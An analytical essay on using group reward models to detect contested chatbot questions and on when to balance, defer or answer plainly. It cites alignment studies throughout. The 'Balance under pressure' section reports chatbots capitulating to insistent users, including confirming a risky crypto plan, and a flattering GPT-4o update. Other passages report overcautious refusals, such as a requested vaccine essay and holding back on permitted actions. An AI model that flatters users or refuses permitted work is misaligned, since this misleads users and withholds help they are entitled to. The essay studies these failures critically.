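This kind of accuracy can be high even when people within every country disagree widely. Suppose two countries answer 41 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and on each one 60 per cent of people in the first country say yes, compared with 40 per cent in the second. Guessing a person's country from whether they mostly said yes would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Yet on any one question, the variance between the countries is 0.01, out of a total of 0.25. That is half the example threshold of 0.02, so comparing group reward models would flag none of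 the 41 questions.

A chatbot answers one question at a time, so small differences between countries that add up over a long survey are of little use for flagging contested questions. The country label helps only on questions where the countries' answers differ widely.

### Variation inside countries

Everyday requests do not seem to be such questions. For the survey that preceded the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues at Meta recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts asked for things like a wedding toast or advice on public speaking. Participants chose among four answers: two that took opposite sides of a value contrast, one that was balanced, and the default answer from Llama, Meta's language model.

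Most prompts used one of two contrasts from research on world values. The first sets "traditional" values (religion, family and authority) against "secular-rational" values (reason and individual choice). The second sets "survival" values (economic and physical security) against "self-expression" values (autonomy and tolerance). The secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5 and the opposite answer 0. The researchers averaged each person's scores on each contrast.

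In all five countries, people's averages clustered around the middle but spread widely in every direction, and the five distributions looked much alike. These contrasts came from survey questions about matters such as God and abortion, where they do separate countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they didn't do so here because the prompts were everyday and non-political. On such prompts, even perfectly accurate country reward models would disagree little, because nearly all the disagreement is between people in the same country.

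Some of the spread is probably chance. Each person saw 20 prompts, about 14 of which used these contrasts. The main analysis left out every case where someone chose the default answer, which Americans did 61 per cent of the time, so a typical American has about three choices left per contrast. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would typically score about 0.24 away from the midpoint. An average near the midpoint doesn't show a taste for balanced answers, since a person who alternates between the two sides gets the same score.

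The researchers then compared people with 21 language models from 2024 and early 2025. The models' answers in English leaned almost entirely towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

That figure also excludes choices of the default answer, which had the models' usual leanings. The default's share ranged from 35 per cent in India to 61 per cent in the United States, so many people were evidently content with a typical chatbot answer, even if they would have picked something different from among the other three.

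### When the candidates are all alike

If all the candidate answers express the same values, group reward models may agree closely on a question that divides the population.

Ordinary sampling produced a traditional answer for only 15 per cent of prompts. If a dispute shows up only when a candidate answer takes the traditional side, even perfect group models would miss it on the other 85 per cent. Coverage of survival values was better, at 30 per cent. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not reliably improve coverage.

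Zhang and colleagues use the term negatively correlated sampling for asking one model for several contrasting answers at once. This method raised coverage to 60 per cent for traditional values and 53 per cent for survival values. Under the same assumption, perfect group models would still miss 40 per cent of disputes over traditional values.

An experiment with PRISM's prompts isolated the effect of the candidate answers on training by keeping the preferences fixed. A language model acted as the annotator and always chose the answer closest to a given value. The researchers then trained a large Llama model on the choices that favoured traditional values. After training, the model gave a more traditional answer than its original version in 53 per cent of comparisons when thetraining data used PRISM's original replies, and in 82 per cent when it used contrasting ones. The same language model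 labelled the data and judged the results, but it did so in both conditions.

A question can draw answers that reflect contrasting values without being contested. One model that had learned survival values from contrasting answers responded to a question about sustainable gardening with tips for gardeners on a budget. People may well differ in how much they like that answer, but few would call the question contested. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence that ordinary sampling fails is stronger than their evidence that their remedy works for values beyond these two contrasts.

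### Prompts with ten annotators

Community Alignment uses this kind of sampling. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and about two-thirds are in languages other than English. Annotators explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidate answers, which is the dataset's most useful feature for testing group models. PRISM, by contrast, has one annotator per prompt.

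Ten annotators are enough to show whether a prompt tends to divide people, but too few to measure a gap between countries. With ten from each of two countries, the measured gap in the share who prefer one answer to the other has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points. Researchers could still test whether group models rank the prompts correctly on average, because errors on single prompts partly cancel over thousands of prompts.

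Comparing countries may take extra work. The team wrote 1,146 prompts in English and had them translated, so many of the 2,582 prompts are probably translations, and the ten annotators for a prompt may all come from one country. If so, researchers would have to match the translations and check that the candidate answers also correspond.

The subject matter of the prompts is a bigger limitation. The team told the model that generated the shared prompts to avoid politics, human and civil rights, hate speech and misinformation. Annotators could raise these topics in their own prompts, but nobody else judged the same answers. So most of the prompts with enough annotators don't require a chatbot to be balanced. Testing the proposal would require the same kind of data on disputed matters such as car-free streets and rent caps.

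### How individuals use a rating scale

Some differences between people have little to do with their country or any other group. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied how 1,394 PRISM participants used the rating slider. The method models person j's rating of an answer as

Rating = α_j × r + β_j

where r is the reward model's score, β_j shows how generously the person rates in general, and α_j shows how far they spread their ratings apart. With few ratings per person, these estimates are unreliable, so the method moves each one towards the population average:

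Final estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × population average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the true variance between people and V is the error variance of the person's own estimate. Suppose τ² is 100, and V falls from 100 after 5 ratings to 25 after 20. If the person's own estimate is 70 and the population average is 60, the final estimate is 65 after 5 ratings and 68 after 20.

This approach lowered the typical error in predicting a rating from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. It predicted better than a single formula for everyone once a person had given 5 ratings, while fitting each person separately took 20 ratings to match the single formula. Predictions got worse for 28 per cent of people.

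Raj then checked whether six traits explained these personal differences: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in generosity, so a developer could not replace the individual estimates with demographic ones.

This is strong evidence about rating habits, but it is little help in judging whether groups prefer different answers. A generous rater adds the same amount to both answers in a pair, so generosity has no effect when researchers turn ratings into choices. The correction left the predicted preference between two answers unchanged, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3 per cent with or without it. Rating habits matter for group models mainly if a developer uses the size of a rating gap to judge how strongly someone feels. Someone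 who uses the whole slider would then seem to feel more strongly than someone who stays between 40 and 60.

The formula also carries a risk for minorities because it moves the estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average. If those people come mostly from under-represented populations, as Raj warns they may, the method will remove some of what makes their preferences distinctive.

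### What reward models memorise about people

Even when a group label does correspond to a difference in the data, the difference may come from how researchers collected it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 random selections of participants, so that each preference pair was in the training data 20 times and held out 5 times. Their measure for a pair is

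Memorisation = average probability of the right choice when trained on the pair − average probability when not

They applied it to PRISM and to English data from Community Alignment. In PRISM, the reward models relied heavily on which of the 21 language models had written a reply. The reward models gave higher scores to replies in the style of popular language models, and memorised the cases where a participant had preferred a reply from a less popular one. The reward models for two countries could therefore diverge because their participants happened to rate replies from different language models. This is most likely in countries with few participants.

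In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics. But almost all of the less-educated people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, months after the first. A reward model trained on their choices would also be a model of the second wave, so a developer could not tell from its scores whether education or recruitment explained a divergence from other groups.

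The models also memorised easy choices, where the person had rated one answer far above the other. A wide rating gap predicted high accuracy on pairs in the training data but was only weakly related to accuracy on unseen pairs. A developer should measure divergence between group models on new questions, because a model's confidence about its training data may not carry over to them.

In PRISM, the models were moderately accurate on replies about politically charged topics, whether or not they had trained on them. Verhoeven and colleagues link these cases to conflicts between users, who prefer different replies depending on their stance. Separate group models would help only if the group labels separated users with opposing stances. These findings are associations and come mainly from a small language model, though a scaled-down version of the study with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

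### Whose opinions the starting model reflects

Group reward models usually start from an existing reward model that already has leanings. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) measured these leanings in seven open reward models using questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, Elle converted a model's scores for the answer options into shares that add up to 1, then compared these with the shares of people in 60 demographic groups who chose each option.

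How well a model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. In a similar comparison with PRISM participants, the best model scored 0.930 for agreement with the whole population and the worst 0.732, where 1 is a perfect match. But when groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the order was similar across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67 and higher correlations among income groups and party supporters. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and furthest from certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

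Part of this pattern may come from the measure. A reward model that gives similar scores to every option will look closer to groups whose members are divided than to groups whose members mostly agree, whatever they agree on. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently.

A shared leaning is still a problem for the proposal. If the starting model is close to one group's preferences and far from another's, the second group's model has further to move, and too little data will make a real dispute look smaller than it is.

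Adding a group's identity to the prompt did not solve this. Elle tried a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question with the group's answer. Most models matched a group's opinions better without these additions. On a separate test of stereotypes, the additions made two models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely. This suggests, like the earlier results from language models acting as judges, that a developer needs people's actual choices and not only a group label.

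### Countries, clusters or individuals

Developers have two main alternatives to countries and demographic groups. They can let an algorithm cluster people who make similar choices, or they can model each person separately.

| | Country or demographic group | Learned cluster | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Many people per group, few choices from each | Several choices per person, on comparable questions | Many choices per person, or heavy sharing between people |
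| Privacy | Requires personal traits such as religion or party | Requires a record linking each person's choices | Builds a profile of each person |
| Stereotyping | High, because members get one shared preference | Lower, until someone names the clusters | Lowest, though sparse data pull people towards the average |
| Can show who disagrees | Yes, by name | Only after studying the members | Yes, person by person |

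Individual models could detect the split over reclining seats, which group models miss because every group divides 50:50. If the predicted probability of choosing A were 0.9 for half the people and 0.1 for the other half, the variance between people would be 0.16. For the two thank-you notes, everyone's probability would be near 0.5, so the variance would be near zero. The developer could then tell conflict from indifference without choosing any groups.

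Modeling individuals is hard because each person provides little data for learning their views on questions they never discussed. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Models of single annotators did badly in the test by Homayounirad and colleagues for similar reasons.

Learned clusters are a compromise, and they would reveal the hidden split in the rent-cap example. Raj reports that P-GenRM, a method that sorts users into learned types, predicted PRISM ratings better than the individual correction did, although it needs more computation for each prediction. The test only covered predicting ratings, so it doesn't show that learned types would also flag contested questions better.

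Demographic labels also have gaps. In Community Alignment, 26 per cent of American annotators either declined to give a political orientation or said they did not think of themselves in those terms, as did 42 per cent in France and 49 per cent in Italy. Reward models for left and right would therefore leave out about half the Italian annotators. Ethnicity was difficult to label too, because France has no usable census data on it, so the team recorded whether people were immigrants instead.

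None of the three approaches needs information about the chatbot's users, so the privacy risk falls on the people who supply training data. Clustering doesn't require asking them about religion or party, but belonging to a cluster of people who make similar choices on abortion and prayer may reveal their beliefs as clearly as a survey answer would.

Stereotyping can enter through evaluation as well as training. Agarwal and colleagues asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values commonly held in their country. This was reasonable because small samples can't represent a nation's preferences. But a country model can do well on this question by exaggerating what people think their compatriots believe. Asking people which answer they prefer themselves, and keeping the individual results, would expose a model that does this.

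A developer could compare groupings by training reward models on the same people grouped by country, by political orientation and by learned cluster, with the same number of groups each time and random groups as a control. The best grouping is the one whose models most accurately predict how new people divide on new questions. To place a new person in a cluster, the developer would use a few of that person's choices and test the prediction on the others. Once the clusters have passed this test, demographic data can help describe their members, and the developer can ask some members why they disagree.

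## When does disagreement call for balance or deferral?

Even if a developer has chosen the groups well and their reward models correctly predict that they prefer different answers, the developer still has to decide whether the chatbot should balance the two sides, defer, ask a question or simply answer. The reason for the disagreement matters to this decision, because the same gap between two groups' scores can have very different causes.

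### Five cases

| Why the groups disagree | Example prompt | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| They rank values differently | "Should euthanasia be legal?" | Describe the law and the main positions, and leave the judgment to the user |
| One group is mistaken about a fact | "Can sleeping with a fan on kill me?" | Say no and briefly explain why |
| They read the request differently | "Explain the rules of football" | Explain one sport, state the assumption and offer the other |
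| They have different tastes | "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" | Write one good toast and offer to change the tone |
| The request would wrong someone else | "Invent a complaint so I can get my tenant out" | Decline to invent one, and explain the lawful ways to end a tenancy |

In every row, one group's model could give answer A a probability of 0.8 and the other's 0.2. The variance would be 0.09 each time, well above the example threshold of 0.02, and the scores alone would not distinguish the cases.

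Of these examples, only the question about euthanasia calls for a balanced answer. Warnings about sleeping with a fan on have long been common in South Korea, so a Korean reward model might favour an answer that repeats them, but presenting both sides would suggest that the danger might be real when it isn't. British and American annotators could prefer different explanations of football without disagreeing about values, because the word refers to a different sport in each country. If one family prefers a solemn toast and the other a joking one, a toast that mixes the two might please neither.

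The tenant isn't part of the conversation. Landlords and renters may disagree about the request, but listing arguments for and against inventing a complaint about her would treat her right not to be lied about as one side's opinion. Listing arguments for and against would raise the same problem for the CoVal prompt about how to avoid hiring women.

Many questions belong in more than one row. The dispute over euthanasia is partly about whether legal safeguards protect vulnerable patients, and studies of countries that allow it can help answer that. It is also about whether people have a right to choose when they die, which no study can settle. A good answer reports the evidence plainly and balances competing views only where values conflict.

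### Neutrality and false balance

Some people would argue that divergence alone justifies a neutral answer. A columnist who takes a side on euthanasia is one voice among many, but a popular chatbot gives similar answers to millions of people, and its developer has no mandate to settle the matter for them. If the developer exempts "settled" questions from neutrality, it also decides which questions are settled. Neutrality can also seem to have little downside, since Stray and colleagues found that people liked a balanced answer almost as much as one from their own side.

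The objection to balancing or deferring whenever group reward models diverge is that it produces false balance. Divergence shows that groups prefer different answers, but it doesn't measure how good their reasons are. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), a user insists that the Earth is flat. The chatbot first mentions the scientific consensus. When the user repeats the claim, the "ideal" reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the chatbot isn't there to persuade them. OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle because it risks reinforcing misinformation.

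OpenAI (2025) changed its flat-Earth example in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. The chatbot now says it understands the user's doubt, then explains that the Earth looks flat from the ground because it is so large. This reply respects the user without presenting the Earth's shape as an open question.

A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a forum post about the 2024 draft, objected to "bothsidesism" in general. The commenter found the habit understandable in institutions that don't want to look biased, but thought it wasn't good enough when the stakes are high. They wanted models to separate facts from values instead.

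If a model automatically stayed neutral whenever the group reward models disagreed, groups would also have an incentive to exaggerate their dissent, as critics from social choice theory warn. A group could make a settled question look open by rejecting the correct answer.

Supporters of the group proposal can reply that a flag should only start a second check to find the cause of the disagreement. This brings back the developer's judgment about what is settled, but automatic neutrality also involves a judgment, since balancing the two sides of the fan question helps the side that is wrong. In the Spec, OpenAI similarly describes refusing to discuss a polarising topic as an implicit endorsement of the status quo. The developer can't avoid judging, just as it can't when choosing a voting rule, but it can publish its criteria.

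### The second check

The first thing to check is whether the answer would help to wrong someone outside the conversation, because the groups cannot consent on that person's behalf, however much they agree. The next things to check are whether evidence settles the question, whether the request has more than one plausible meaning, and whether the groups differ only over style. If none of these explains the disagreement, a conflict of values is the most likely cause and a balanced answer is reasonable.

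A language model could carry out this check, but older models were poor at a similar task. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definitive answer, mixed with others that did. Some of the questions without a definitive answer were subjective, some rested on a false premise, and some left out a necessary detail, such as the weight of a dog that needed medicine. A reply to one of these passed if it avoided a definitive answer, for example by adding caveats or asking for the missing detail.

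The models did well on questions nobody knows the answer to, but often gave definitive answers to the other kinds. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones, and two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the versions without that training. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. The test is also less strict than the second check requires, because a reply could pass without identifying the right reason for caution.

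People also agree more easily that a case needs caution than on the reason. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three annotators whether an AI agent should act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse in 156 situations, such as deleting a file or moving a meeting. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.54 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses was right. A developer should therefore expect some disputes about the second check as well.

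### When every group agrees

A developer who runs the second check only on flagged questions will miss errors that all the groups share. Many parents in many countries believe that sugar makes children hyperactive, although controlled trials have not found this effect. Reward models for those countries might all favour an answer that confirms the belief. Their divergence would be close to zero, so the question would not be flagged and the chatbot would confidently give the wrong answer.

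The groups can also agree because the people affected aren't in any of them. Suppose a shopkeeper asks how to stop teenagers gathering outside, and one candidate answer recommends a device that emits a high-pitched tone most adults can't hear. If the annotators are all adults, every group might like this answer. The teenagers would object, and so might the parents of babies who can hear the tone but can't complain. Adding more countries would not help, because teenagers and babies would be missing from those countries' data too.

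A developer needs to check facts and harm to third parties on every query, whether or not the groups disagree. It should also have people, including some whom the annotators don't represent, read a random sample of unflagged answers. On the gravest moral questions, OpenAI's Model Spec likewise doesn't make the answer depend on how many people agree. It says a chatbot should state plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

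### What developers' policies ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec separates several of the five cases. On factual questions, the chatbot should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On matters of taste, it should chat while respecting the user's preferences. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. For example, the chatbot should just say yes if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

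When a topic has several sides, the chatbot should give the best arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards can conflict. If 40 per cent of people hold a view with almost no evidence behind it, the view would get a long account based on acceptance but a short one based on evidence. The rule for factual questions suggests that evidence should take priority, but the Spec gives no formula for questions that mix facts and values. Group reward models could help to estimate acceptance, but they do not measure evidential support.

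Under the rule on unclear requests, what the chatbot should do depends on how bad a wrong guess would be. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the chatbot should assume they mean the city in New York and mention that there are other Rochesters. If a user asks for the roster of "the Giants" and nothing indicates the sport, it should ask which team they mean or cover them all.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out a similar policy for political topics. Claude should offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, use neutral terms and avoid unsolicited opinions. If someone asks for the best case for a viewpoint, Claude should usually be able to make that case in terms the viewpoint's supporters would recognise. These standards apply to Anthropic's own products, and companies that build on Claude can set different ones.

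Both developers treat neutrality as a default that users can change. For example, a person who asks for an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys should get one, without a paragraph on the benefits of taller buildings. A group-divergence flag should therefore not override an explicit request for one side. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) adds that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion unless the model would be causing significant harm.

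Anthropic tested its policy with 1,350 pairs of matching prompts written from opposite political sides. Claude Opus 4.1 treated both sides with similar care in 95 per cent of pairs, as judged by another Claude model, but mentioned opposing views in only 46 per cent of its replies. The figures can differ this much because a model can write two equally good one-sided essays.

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested for something closer to the opposite. It took public controversies from Wikipedia and asked models to explain why they believed one side, then separately why they believed the other. A model scored well if its two answers expressed the same view, a neutral view or a refusal to take sides. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and GPT-4.1 scored 23. A chatbot that argues either side on request would do well on Anthropic's test and badly on this one, so GPT-4.1's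 low score may partly reflect obedience to the user. Before measuring balance, a developer has to decide whether it means equal help for both sides or a stable position held by the model.

### Stress-testing the rules

Written policies also leave gaps, and disagreement can help to find them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps by comparing how different chatbots answered difficult requests. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models then wrote user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, as well as versions of each request in which the user already leaned towards one value. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

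Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers used these descriptions to score the real answers. Their measure of disagreement is

D = the larger of SD(scores on the first value) and SD(scores on the second value)

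where SD is the standard deviation across models. Suppose a company asks whether to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions, and five models score 5, 5, 2, 2 and 1 on social equity but 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4 on business effectiveness. The standard deviations are about 1.7 and 0.5, so D is 1.7. The researchers counted anything from 1.5 upwards as high disagreement.

They then tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in OpenAI's Model Spec. Three language models judged the answers from five OpenAI models against the Spec by majority vote. The researchers were most interested in scenarios where all five models failed, meaning the judges found every answer non-compliant or ambiguous. If five very different answers all break the Spec's rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them.

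| Scenarios compared | All five models failed |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all scenarios | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 5.1% |
| Lowest range of disagreement | 0.7% |
| Highest range of disagreement | 9.7% |

The ratio is about 5 in the first comparison and more than 13 in the second. When the researchers read examples, they found conflicts between principles. In some cases, helping the user broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. In the pricing case, one answer favoured equity and another favoured the market, and both broke the rule on objectivity.

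The judges also disagreed with one another, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. One judge found nothing false in an answer that left out both topics and accepted it, while another thought the omission made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such disputes show where the rules need clearer definitions or more examples.

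These results support sending flags to the people who write the rules. A balanced answer would not have fixed the pricing case, because the problem was an unclear account of what objectivity requires. A rule-writer can clarify it, and the clarification will apply to every later query of that kind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists ambiguities that lead to different behaviour among the usual reasons for updating the Spec.

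The evidence is indirect, though, because the disagreement was between language models rather than groups of people. The five OpenAI models were all supposed to follow the same rules, so differences between them suggest that the rules are unclear. Differences between a Chilean and an Israeli reward model might come from the populations instead. Single failures were also much more common in the high-disagreement scenarios, so some of the increase may reflect harder requests. Even in the highest range, at least one model passed in about 90 per cent of scenarios.

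Agreement between models also hid some problems. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers considered this a breach of the rule on presenting any point of view, partly because vaccine safety has become politically controversial. That reason is weak, since controversy doesn't change the evidence. A better reason is that the user asked for an essay, not the chatbot's own assessment. OpenAI's survey on collective alignment gives a similar rule about "any point on the opinion spectrum" as an example of a sentence that people could read in several ways.

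### Balance under pressure

Correctly flagging a question as contested and having a clear rule for answering it achieve little if the chatbot drops its balanced answer as soon as the user objects. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a chatbot can represent many views across its conversations while telling each user what that user already believes. They want it to acknowledge the limits of any view it expresses ("scoping"), point out conflicts with other reasonable views ("signalling"), and change its position only for good reasons ("repair").

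In one of their examples, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The chatbot explains why this is risky. The user offers no new argument, but calls the chatbot too cautious and asks it just to confirm the plan, which it does.

The researchers wrote 198 conversations of this kind, in which the user's second message always expressed insistence or displeasure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 per cent of them. Independent coders judged that 18.4 per cent of its revisions rested on a good reason, 49.1 per cent were capitulation, and the rest were mixed. GPT-4o, an older model, moved towards the user's view in 81.4 per cent of the 100 conversations it received. Both models resisted best when the claim could be checked against evidence, and gave way most on personal and professional matters.

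The researchers also combine the three behaviours into a score:

Score = scoping × signalling × repair

Scoping and signalling are each scored 0 or 1. Repair is scored 1 if the model holds firm with a justification or revises for a good reason, 0.5 for a mixed revision and 0 for capitulation. The reported average of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit the formula. Only 11.6 per cent of its second replies included scoping, and the rest should score zero, so the average can't exceed 0.116. The separate counts are more reliable, but they probably overstate capitulation because coders had to record unclear revisions that way. About a third of the users' claims were also broadly correct to begin with.

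Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that whether a reason counts as "principled" depends on who is judging. Some coders would accept a revision based on someone's personal experience, but those who accept only published research would reject it.

OpenAI's Model Spec already forbids a chatbot from changing its stance solely to agree with the user, but a rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, in breach of the Spec. The update added a reward signal intended to make better use of user feedback.

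Disagreement between group reward models is unlikely to reveal flattery. If people in every group enjoy being agreed with, every group's model will score the flattering reply highly and the divergence will be low. A developer can reduce the risk by removing the user's opinion from the question before measuring divergence, and by keeping the question flagged as contested for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot could then change its answer if the user offered new evidence, but not just because they repeated themselves.

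### What false alarms cost

Most flags may be wrong, although the discussion so far has assumed that they are correct. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 queries are contested, and a detector catches 60 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 30 per cent of the rest. These rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65, close to the best result in *Diverging Preferences*.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
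| Contested | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not contested | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 315 | 685 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 315 flagged queries are contested. A flag still roughly doubles the chance that a query is contested, from 5 to 9.5 per cent.

If every flag triggers an automatic balanced answer, 285 users get one they don't need. Let B be the benefit of balance on a contested question and C the average cost on any other. The policy helps overall only if

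30 × B > 285 × C

so the benefit must be at least 9.5 times the cost. This could hold if most false alarms were about matters of taste, where an extra option does little harm. It is much less likely if many were about medicine or other factual matters. In the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a false alarm can turn the first into the second.

A clarifying question avoids false balance, but it interrupts all 315 users. If each needs 20 seconds to reply, the 285 unnecessary questions waste 95 minutes of users' time per 1,000 queries, and some users will leave without answering. A chatbot that asks which values matter most to the user on a question such as euthanasia may also just repeat the user's own view. Models already misjudge when to stop. In Pochampally's tests, ten recent models held back in 19 to 29 per cent of the cases where most annotators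 would have let them act, and went ahead in 20 to 59 per cent of the cases where most would not.

Human review is the most accurate option and the most expensive. At three minutes per flag, reviewers would need almost 16 hours for each 1,000 queries. A service with a million queries a day would need about 2,250 reviewers, each working seven hours. Users would also have to wait for their answers.

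An automated second check makes the first two options more practical. Suppose it keeps 80 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 24 correct flags and about 29 false ones, so almost half are right, and a balanced answer now needs to do only slightly more good when a flag is right than harm when it is wrong. However, the system finds 24 of the 50 contested queries instead of 30. The figures also depend on the second check not repeating the detector's mistakes, which it might do if both used the same language model.

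Human reviewers are more useful after the conversation than during it. They could read 100 flagged queries in five hours and expect to find nine or ten that were really contested. If several were about euthanasia, the rule-writers could decide how the chatbot should handle the topic, and later queries about it would not need to be flagged. Users wouldn't notice false alarms, because the chatbot would already have answered their queries normally.

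Whether the benefits of flagging outweigh the harms also depends on where people use the chatbot. On a site for political debate, 300 of every 1,000 queries might be contested. The same detector would raise 180 correct flags and 210 false ones, so 46 per cent of its flags would be correct even without a second check.
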